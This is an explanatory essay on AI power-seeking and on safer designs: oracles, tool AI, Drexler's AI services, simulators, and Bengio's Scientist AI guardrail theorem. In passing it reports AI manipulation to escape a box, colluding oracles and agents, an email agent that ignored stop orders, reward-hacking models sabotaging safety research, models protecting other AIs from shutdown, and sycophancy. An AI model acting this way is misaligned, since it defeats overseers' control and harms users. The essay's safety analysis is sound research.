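Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would reverse that preference, and under other rearrangements he might prefer many other crimes. But the number of such rearrangements doesn't make him any more likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. An AI that learns its values from reasonably good training may likewise be no more likely to end up with a harmful rearrangement.

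Carlsmith points out that an AI may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad adds that an AI might pursue some power without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he hopes to receive his monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The catastrophe argument works only if an AI cares so little about such things that it would accept the end of human control.

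He doubts that training will produce one, partly because language models understand morality well. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4o is an old model and a model with real tools may not do what it says it would in an imaginary case. A model may also understand a moral objection without acting on it. Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

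Training could also make power-seeking more likely by shaping a model's goals. People want to cure diseases, build companies and win elections, and money, information and influence help with nearly all such projects. A model that learns its goals from human writing and work will mostly learn goals of this kind. A goal drawn at random from all possible goals would probably concern some arrangement of the world that nobody has a word for, and it is unclear whether money or influence would help achieve it. The model may also learn to like power for its own sake, a drive that Ngo thinks evolution gave to people directly. Training could strengthen that drive if gathering resources and permissions often leads to higher scores.

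But a model trained on human writing also learns the limits that people put on ambition, such as laws, promises and a hatred of tyranny. The larger models that Mazeika and colleagues questioned were more opposed to outcomes that gave AI coercive power. Such a model might therefore seek power roughly as ambitious people do, by acquiring money and allies while mostly staying within those limits.

How reassuring this is depends on why people respect those limits. Thorstad says that most people do not try to rule the world both because they would fail and because they would not enjoy it. A very capable AI might be much more likely to succeed. If it had learned people's dislike of domination, it might still not try, but an AI that had learned to hold back because it expected to fail would have less reason for restraint as its abilities grew.

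## Oracles, tools and AI services as alternatives to agents

The arguments about power-seeking apply to AI systems that have goals and the means to act on them. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers developed three designs for very capable AI that would limit either the goals or the means. An oracle only answers questions. A tool works out plans and leaves people to carry them out. AI services divide work among many systems, each with a limited task.

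| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question | An answer | Whoever reads the answer | The oracle may choose an answer for its effect on the reader |
| Tool | A goal and a fixed body of data | Plans, with their predicted effects | The user, if they like a plan | The user may be unable to check the plan |
| AI services | A task with limits on time and resources | A finished piece of work | Many task-focused systems, under human direction | The system that coordinates the others may itself be an agent |

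### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper examines various ways to control an oracle and concludes that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

The danger comes from the exception in the definition. An oracle that sought more power could use its answers to flatter, bribe or blackmail the people who read them, or give advice whose side effects lead to its release. In informal tests of this, one person played an AI locked in a box and another played its supervisor. The player in the box surprisingly often talked the supervisor into letting them out.

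In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape more than anything else, and that at least one possible answer would let it escape. They then looked for designs that would be both safe and useful under these worst-case assumptions.

One of their designs, the counterfactual oracle, earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic judge later scores its accuracy against what happened in the world. The rest of the time, the system gives the oracle a score of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because people read it only after the score is fixed.

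A suitable score for a numerical question is

*R* = −*I* × (*F* − *o*)²

*F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise. If *F* averages *m* when the answer is hidden, the expected score on a hidden answer is −(*m* − *o*)² minus the variance of *F*, which the oracle cannot affect. The oracle therefore scores best by answering *m*, its prediction of the true value if nobody sees the answer.

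Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on the ones people read.

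That remaining error is a consequence of making the network safe. If its score had depended on published forecasts, the network could have earned a perfect score by predicting 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But the forecast itself would have caused 4.5 of that profit.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks is hoping for a self-negating prophecy, a forecast that turns out wrong because people act on it. A counterfactual oracle suits this purpose well because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. If it predicts that a flood will kill 300 people, the town can evacuate. The paper also describes a variant in which the oracle plans as though its answer will be hidden, so nobody actually has to hide any answers.

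The original design works only for questions that an automatic judge can settle without anyone having read the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must be prepared to test the treatment even if the answer is hidden. If it is hidden, they also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, which might be just 1% of the total.

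Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, which in the extreme case is just yes or no. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but people read its answer before it is scored, so it can still influence events. For example, the oracle might have to name the share that will rise most next week, when ten shares are each likely to rise by about 4%. If its recommendation adds another 5%, whichever share it names will rise most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it.

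Combining several low-bandwidth oracles can also undo the protection. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can score the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Designers who check the 32 answers available to each oracle learn little about whether the 1,024 combinations are safe. They can avoid this problem by scoring the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second.

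Both designs assume that the oracle's only goal is a high score on the current question. As Turner argued about RL in general, training does not guarantee this. An oracle that had learned a different goal could pursue it through the answers people read, and giving it a score of zero would not prevent this. The designs therefore control an oracle whose goal is already known, which leaves out much of the difficulty of aligning a trained model.

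### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI, Holden Karnofsky said that the literature on oracles had missed a simpler option, the tool. He said that researchers pictured an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, whereas a tool has no motives to contain. The relevant part is available as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

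Karnofsky's tool and agent both start by calculating the best action from a given set of data. The only difference is that the tool then displays that action alongside other good options, while the agent carries it out. Some programs can do either. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

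*Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that ranked the first plan higher would carry it out, but a tool would only display the plans, and its user would reject the first.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is an action. He said the tool could treat its present data as fixed and report what other data would be useful. People could let it collect particular kinds of data without their approval once that had proved safe. When others argued that a self-improving AI must become an agent, he suggested a process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a better tool. He thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, since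 nearly all existing software could run as a tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this account of software in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and factory robots move their arms without first suggesting the action to a person. People notice the programs that prompt them for input, but most code doesn't, usually because prompting would take too much time or effort, or because the person's answer would add too little. The growth of agents since then has supported Yudkowsky on this point.

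Yudkowsky mainly argues that the word "display" obscures much of the difficulty. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and a player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of continuations. A more advanced tool might recommend a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a protein that cures cancer. Nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as the tool predicted.

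The obvious remedy, making the tool choose plans and explanations that its users can understand, means that it chooses outputs partly for their effect on a person's mind. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, which he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that this report will lead the patient to commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Scoring the report for accuracy would not prevent this, since the prediction comes true, and scoring only how good the outcome is for the patient would allow the tool to tell lies that benefit the patient.

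This doesn't refute Karnofsky's original proposal, in which a fixed interface displays the results and nothing optimises them to be persuasive. That works for a route on a map because anyone can read a map. It becomes a problem when plans are too complicated for people to read, which is also when they would gain most from superhuman help.

Modern chatbots have the problem in a mild form. Developers train them partly on people's reactions to their answers, so training favours answers that please people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, which it attributed partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A chatbot can therefore acquire a tendency to influence its readers even if all it can do is write to them.

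Karnofsky once suspected that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts worried about the goals of advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he no longer believed these experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned.

### Whether a tool would recommend becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that tools will tend to turn into agents. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more effective than any of the others. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

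Whether this argument is circular depends on how far it goes. Suppose a delivery company asks a tool how to cut its costs. The tool predicts that moving the depots would save 15% and that letting the tool run the dispatch system would save 22%, so it lists the dispatch plan first. Karnofsky's first instruction is enough to produce this ranking, even if the tool has no goal. The argument does depend on the premise that the AI would do the job better by acting than by advising, which Gwern later tried to establish. So far the argument isn't circular, but it isn't alarming either, since the company can read the plan and reject it.

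Armstrong adds that a tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its "preferences". This argument is circular, because a tool that hides something to get its plan accepted must already have a preference about whether people accept it. Karnofsky's tool has no such preference and only ranks plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out.

Armstrong also raises a more worrying possibility that avoids the circularity. A complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect. The best plan for the delivery company might include 10,000 lines of new software that query the AI every second and act on its advice. If nobody at the company understood the software, they could approve an agent without knowing it. This could happen without any intent to deceive on the tool's part, because it would be searching through many plans for one that saves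 a lot of money, and such plans tend to make heavy use of the AI.

In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, one reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that keeps making them. The objection holds for an agent with an unlimited goal. But as a commenter pointed out in reply, telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits only the tool, not what happens when someone carries out the plan.

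Companies gave language models access to files, browsers and email because customers wanted them to do the work, so the models did not have to trick anyone into granting it. Many of these products still have a setting that makes them suggest actions instead of taking them, but that setting can be much weaker than the separation Karnofsky described.

A case from February 2026, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows why. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began clearing out her email and continued while she sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop.

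Karnofsky's tool could not have failed in this way, because it contains no instruction to delete anything. Yue's agent was able to delete email and had been told not to. Developers can regain the tool's stronger protection by removing the agent's ability to delete email, but users then have to do the deleting themselves, which is the work they wanted to hand over.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler starts from how companies develop AI and the products they sell, which perform tasks such as translation, image recognition and search. He argues that such services could expand to cover every task people want done, at a superhuman level, without anybody building a single general agent.

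Drexler's main innovation is to treat the development of AI as another set of services. Suppose a court needs a system that summarises evidence in Icelandic. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, another suggests designs, and others build, test, monitor and upgrade the result. A collection of services that can produce any new service on request is as general as a single mind that can learn any task. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, makes this point by saying that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Customers can still order agents for particular tasks, but progress in AI does not depend on an agent that improves itself.

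Drexler's favourite example is translation. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and the task is over. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of medicine, history and psychology, since a translator who doesn't understand a medical record will make mistakes translating it. But broad knowledge doesn't give the system a reason to plan beyond the document.

Training could even discourage such planning if it rewards efficiency. Suppose a perfect translation earns 100 points and each second of computation subtracts 1. A system that translates a document perfectly in 5 seconds scores 95. If it spends another 3 seconds working out how to get more translation work, it scores 92, because the score depends only on this document and the planning earns no points. Drexler says optimising a system for a bounded task therefore constrains it, and he applies the same reasoning to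 the service that builds translators.

The example depends on what the developer measures. If the developer scored the translator by how often customers came back, those 3 seconds might raise its score overall. The example also describes which behaviour earns a high score, but a model may do well on a bounded task for reasons that extend beyond it. Shah has said he would still worry about this even if developers trained every system for a specific task.

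Drexler suggests scoring an AI adviser's plan by the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose a plan would save a company $10 million but has a 20% chance of acceptance, while a weaker plan would save $4 million and has a 90% chance. The expected savings are $2 million for the better plan and $3.6 million for the weaker one, so an adviser scored on actual savings would recommend the weaker plan or try to make the better one more persuasive. An adviser scored on savings given acceptance would recommend the better plan and gain nothing from persuasion. However, this method requires someone to estimate the results of advice that clients didn't follow. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour advisers whose messages appeal to clients for the wrong reasons.

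### Whether integrated agents beat services

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) argues that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single integrated agent.

Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly into subtasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the comments. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so a single system with those abilities may need fewer resources than many services that each need them.

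Shah raised a similar objection, and Drexler replied that integration seems simpler only because it hides the mechanism. He argued that an agent that knows both organic chemistry and ancient Greek still needs some way to apply the right knowledge to each task, and that a set of services can use the same methods. He expects direct links between such distant subjects to be rare. Shah answered that, given enough data and computation, an integrated system will outperform a modular one on any given task, although he agreed that the modular system would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

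Language models have mostly supported Ngo and Shah's view on this point. Drexler had expected specialised systems, but one model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. In 2023 he conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated than services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed and that people would probably build them.

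Drexler was more successful in predicting how people would organise the work. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him with realising before ChatGPT that the first truly powerful AI would be a collection of interacting services instead of one inscrutable agent, and calls this one of his most useful insights. But many of these services are now agents running on general models, so Drexler's picture describes the roles better than the systems that fill them.

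A recent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof checker Lean combined agents with bounded tasks and independent checking. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in the 1990s. According to an account that the forum user Mo Putera quotes, a team of agents produced the Lean version in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens from one general-purpose model. The project kept the statements of theorems in separate files from their proofs, which gave the agents many bounded tasks with clear connections. Lean checked the finished proof, so nobody had to trust the agents, but most work has no checker that reliable.

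### Whether a group of services becomes an agent

Ngo's other main objection is that even if services can do everything an integrated agent can, something has to choose which services to use and combine their results. For large projects, that overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for years. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo also expects companies to remove people who no longer improve on the AI's decisions, until one combined system runs the company with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

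In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler answers the objection about overseers by dividing up the overseer's job, much as large organisations do. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with the help of other AI systems. Specialised systems carry out the parts, each with a limited budget and limited authority, while others monitor the results. He argues that this structure can be trustworthy even if individual components are not, because collusion would be difficult between components with different training and opposing roles.

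Drexler accepts that a system with a persistent, unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and preserve itself. But he denies that high ability requires such a goal, and says that bounded tasks do not create incentives to do these things.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that last claim. Each agent had a bounded task, yet some sought resources for the group, and agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together. Their cooperation resembles the case of the two oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message, though on a much larger scale.

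The attack is weaker evidence against Drexler's structure as a whole. Most of the agents ran on the same model and had much the same interest in how the scorer worked, and none of them had the job of catching the others. Such a team lacks the differences in training and the opposing roles that Drexler relies on. But it is also the cheapest kind to build, since a company can run thousands of copies of its best model. Developers who want Drexler's safeguards will have to add them deliberately and test whether they work.

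### Aguirre's limit on combined abilities

Developers who can build oracles, tools and services can still choose to build agents instead. In a 2025 essay, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that governments restrict some of what developers may build. He takes AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Such a system could replace people in most kinds of work, and its developers could not predict how it would pursue its goals.

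Aguirre argues that most of the benefits need only one or two of these properties. A program that predicts how proteins fold is extremely good at one problem but does nothing by itself. A self-driving car drives well by itself but cannot do anything else. A chatbot that waits for each question can be general and intelligent with little autonomy. Aguirre calls such systems "tool AI", a broader use of "tool" than Karnofsky's because it includes the self-driving car.

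Under his proposal, regulation becomes stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. Developers of a system with all three would need official approval before training it and would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Until countries agree to lift the limit, he would also allow no one to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or 10²⁰ operations per second to run one.

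A rule that binds every company would remove much of the competitive pressure that Gwern describes. The main difficulty is enforcing the limit on autonomy. Regulators can count chips and estimate computation, but the same model may work as a chatbot for one customer and as an agent for another. Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse already combine a general model with considerable freedom to act, and companies are competing to make agents more general and more autonomous.

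Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one system. A company could build something like Carlsmith's automated chief executive out of services that each comply with the rule, so the limits would have to apply to what the services do together.

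## Predictors without goals of their own

Armstrong and O'Rorke designed their oracles for an AI whose goal is already known. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would rather build an AI that has no goal. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he asks whether goals can be completely separated from an understanding of the world, although they are not in humans. The obvious candidate for such an AI is a system trained only to predict. Pretrained language models are the closest existing examples.

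### Simulators and their characters

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a pretrained language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how the world develops but have no goals, though some things in the world, such as people, do. Similarly, the model determines how a text develops, and the characters in the text may have goals that the model lacks.

If a model is given the record of a chess game in which White has already lost a queen and both rooks through blunders, it will probably write another bad move, because that is the likely continuation. If the record names two grandmasters and opens with strong play, the same model will write strong moves. A model with the goal of making White win would predict the first game badly, and pretraining would penalise it.

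Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a related point in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a language model may claim to have picked one without having done so. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model in conversation keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text goes on.

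They also warn that role-play can do real harm, a risk that the blackmail tests later illustrated. A predictor without goals is therefore safe only if people are careful about which characters it predicts and what those characters can do.

### Choosing what to predict

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied how to get useful text from a predictive model. They proposed describing a situation in which somebody would have written such a text and letting the model predict it. For example, a user could give the model the title page of an excellent paper on AI safety, dated a few years ahead, and ask for the rest.

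But an AI might be the most likely author of such a paper. Suppose the model predicts that people will write 90% of that year's papers and AI systems 10%. If one human paper in 1,000 is good enough to fit the description, and one AI paper in ten is, then the chance that an AI wrote a paper that fits is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0009), or about 92%. The model would then predict what that AI would write. If it predicts that future AI systems will be deceptive, an accurate prediction could contain a deception, even though the model itself has no goal of deceiving anyone.

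Users can make the model more likely to predict human-written text, for instance by choosing an earlier date or describing a world in which AI research has stopped. But the model then predicts only what people could plausibly have written. The approach gets riskier as users ask for work further beyond human ability, which is what they would most want from a very capable AI.

### How later training selects a character

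Chatbots are no longer pure predictors, because developers train them further to behave as assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers describe this training as mostly selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many the model learned to simulate in pretraining. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

When Anthropic trained a model to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for power. This may be because cheating suggests a character who is dishonest in general. The wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared when the instructions asked for the cheating, perhaps because doing as asked reveals little about a person's character.

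A second 2026 study from Anthropic, *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the internal activity of three open-weight models that measures how far a model is from its usual Assistant character. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that pressed the model about its own nature, tended to move it away from that character, while coding conversations did not. Keeping activity along this direction within its normal range made the models less likely to adopt harmful characters.

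If a model's goals belong to a character it plays, developers can influence them by changing the examples the character learns from. But Anthropic's researchers leave open whether the network also has goals outside that character. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 suggests that extensive reinforcement learning can add goals that did not come from any character in the training text.

Bengio worries that models can acquire goals from both imitation and RL. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as reward-seeking, but easy to explain as imitation of people, who protect others like themselves. His proposal, the Scientist AI, therefore avoids both imitation and RL.

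### The Scientist AI

Bengio and twelve co-authors introduced the Scientist AI design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its two parts are a world model, which generates theories that could explain a body of observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back 0.05.

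The 2025 paper argues that such a system has no room for goals, because a perfectly trained one would have only one correct probability to report for each question, and an agent needs at least two possible answers to influence its users. But any real network is only partly trained, and its errors leave some room for goals. Much of the later work is about those errors.

| Version | Part that proposes explanations | Part that gives probabilities | Main development |
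|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | World model | Inference machine | The basic design |
| March 2026 | Generator | Estimator | A ban on training signals that depend on a prediction's effects |
| June 2026 | Explainer | Predictor | A theorem about the risk of training a dangerous predictor |

In the March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator evaluates each one before it has any effect. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the June 2026 version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Ordinary software, which they call the scaffold, sends questions to the Predictor and decides whether to release its answers.

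### Turning statements into evidence

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Bengio and colleagues would first rewrite the training text so that every sentence in it is true. Suppose an advertisement contains this sentence about an invented sleeping pill:

"Nightwell cures insomnia."

The rewritten version would be:

"An advertisement by Nightwell's maker, published in 2025, claimed: 'Nightwell cures insomnia.'"

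The claim that Nightwell cures insomnia may be false, but the statement that an advertisement makes this claim is true even if the pill is useless. Only direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proved results would still be stated as plain facts. During training, the system has to explain why the advertisement appeared by considering possible causes, including that Nightwell cures insomnia. Users can later ask whether Nightwell cures insomnia, rather than what somebody would say about it.

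How much a statement counts depends on its source. Suppose the chance that Nightwell works is 10% before any evidence. Its maker would advertise it as a cure 95% of the time if it works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it works after the advertisement appears is

(0.10 × 0.95)/(0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

We have learned something about the maker from the advertisement, but almost nothing about the pill. If an independent trial would succeed 80% of the time for a pill that works and 5% of the time for one that doesn't, one successful trial would raise the probability that the pill works from 10% to 64%. A thousand copies of the advertisement would add little evidence to the first, because one marketing decision explains them all.

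The result of such an update is called a Bayesian posterior. The Scientist AI's target is a posterior over a huge number of statements at once. The calculation starts with a prior, which gives some weight to every possible causal model of the world and more weight to shorter ones. It then reweights the models by how well they explain the data. The correct answer to a question is the weighted average of all the models' answers. No computer can calculate this average exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it, with a training loss that reaches zero only if every answer matches the posterior.

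Bengio and colleagues call such a system honest, meaning that its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects of giving them. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting and the loss must achieve, but they do not give a finished procedure for either.

A harder problem is whether the network will learn that the factual form of a sentence means the sentence is true. In subjects such as history and psychology, nearly all the data would consist of claims, so the network might instead learn that the factual form means "what a well-informed person would say". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the first meaning, because one fact can explain what many people said in different languages and contexts more compactly than a separate account of each statement can. This is plausible when sources disagree or somebody has taken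 measurements, but less convincing when nearly everyone shares the same mistake, because the shared belief then explains what they wrote at least as well as the truth does.

Researchers could test this assumption by comparing the Predictor's answers about "Nightwell cures insomnia" with its answers about "A sleep researcher said that Nightwell cures insomnia", and by checking whether translating or rewording the first sentence changes the probability it assigns.

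### Keeping effects out of the training signal

A predictor can make its forecasts come true by influencing events. LawZero's example is a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then loses on purpose. Bengio says earlier researchers expected to train oracles by rewarding them for good future predictions. Such an oracle might lie now to obtain more computing power, or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

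The Scientist AI instead learns from a fixed set of past data. Its developers must not reward or select a version of the Predictor for what its answers cause, a condition called consequence invariance. They also must not choose between saved versions based on how well they forecast events after release, because a version might have done well by causing the events it forecast. Developers may add data collected after release to the training set for a later system and treat them like any other observations.

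The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if it is higher, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so a predictor free to choose between them would be choosing how likely the bank is to fail.

The proposed solution is to ask the Predictor a separate question about each possible forecast: if this number were published, how likely would the bank be to fail? Each question has one correct answer. The scaffold then looks for a forecast *q* that satisfies

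*q* = *Q*(failure | the system publishes *q*)

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate. Here it finds 5% and 90%, and chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. Sometimes no forecast qualifies. If a low forecast makes the bank careless, so that it fails 60% of the time, and a high one brings a rescue that cuts the risk to 20%, then any published number will be wrong. The scaffold can then publish the number that comes closest or publish nothing.

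This moves the decision out of the network, but somebody still has to make it, and the decision depends on accurate answers about forecasts that nobody publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. The counterfactual oracle avoided the problem by predicting only what would happen if nobody read its answer, but such a prediction is less useful when people will read it.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast between those limits is therefore correct, so a predictor with the goal of keeping the marker near +10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above.

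A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this, because it must give mirror-image forecasts for mirror-image positions. If it forecasts 75% at +5, it must forecast 25% at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10. It could still hold the marker at zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. A future in which one company controls the world's computers has no obvious mirror image.

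They also require this symmetry only of the training process. A partly trained network will almost never have the symmetry itself, because its errors will be lopsided.

### The theorem about dangerous predictors

The June 2026 theorem is about these partly trained networks and assumes that a guardrail checks every answer before release. The guardrail is the Predictor itself, which estimates how likely a specified harm is if the scaffold releases the answer and how likely it is otherwise. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount, the scaffold withholds it. LawZero imagines a question about making a toxin where releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without release, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

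A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, releasing its answers over the whole period of use would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. The exact posterior, not the flawed network, supplies the probabilities for this test. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

All the networks that could result from random initialisation can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous networks within a band.

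The proof is short. After any number of steps, the network is in one of the bands. In each band, the original share of dangerous networks is at most *R*, and the chance that the network is dangerous is at most *C* times that share. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is at most *C* × *R*. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability and so gives no assurance of safety.

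The theorem requires only that *C* is finite and that training never reaches a kind of network that was impossible at the start. The reassurance comes from the further claim that *C* and *R* are both small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but have not proved.

They expect *C* to be small because the training signal contains no information about the effects of answers. Training might still favour dangerous networks by accident, if those networks shared some feature that helps reduce the loss.

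They expect *R* to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. For example, if the Predictor were the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, it might have to wrongly approve 100 manipulative replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in all, for those users to become severely ill. If 1% of the networks in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

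But errors in neural networks are often far from independent. A single flaw, such as a tendency to overlook slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one network in 10,000 had that flaw, *R* would be at least one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous networks could be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. Whether harmful errors have a common cause matters more than the rest of the mathematics, and only experiments on trained networks are likely to settle that question.

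Bengio's informal explanation makes the result sound stronger than it is. He told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could not do, and that such a network could do little evil. But *R* is a share within each band, so a well-trained predictor should be compared with the extremely rare random networks that happen to be just as accurate, and those would be very capable. Nobody can generate enough random networks to find even one that accurate. Bengio and colleagues accept that *R* and *C* cannot be computed directly, and that searching for dangerous networks could disprove a claim that *R* is small but could not confirm it.

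### What the theorem assumes about harm

The guardrail can also fail when the Predictor's answers are exactly right, because answers that are acceptable individually might be unacceptable together. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.02, and 1,000 answers each raise it by 0.01. If these effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Developers therefore have to limit the total increase as well as the increase from each answer. Bengio and colleagues leave the best way of doing so to future work.

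The standard of safety is the posterior, which is limited to what the data reveal. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor may recommend it. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, training data chosen to produce a harmful predictor, or honest mistakes that require no coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

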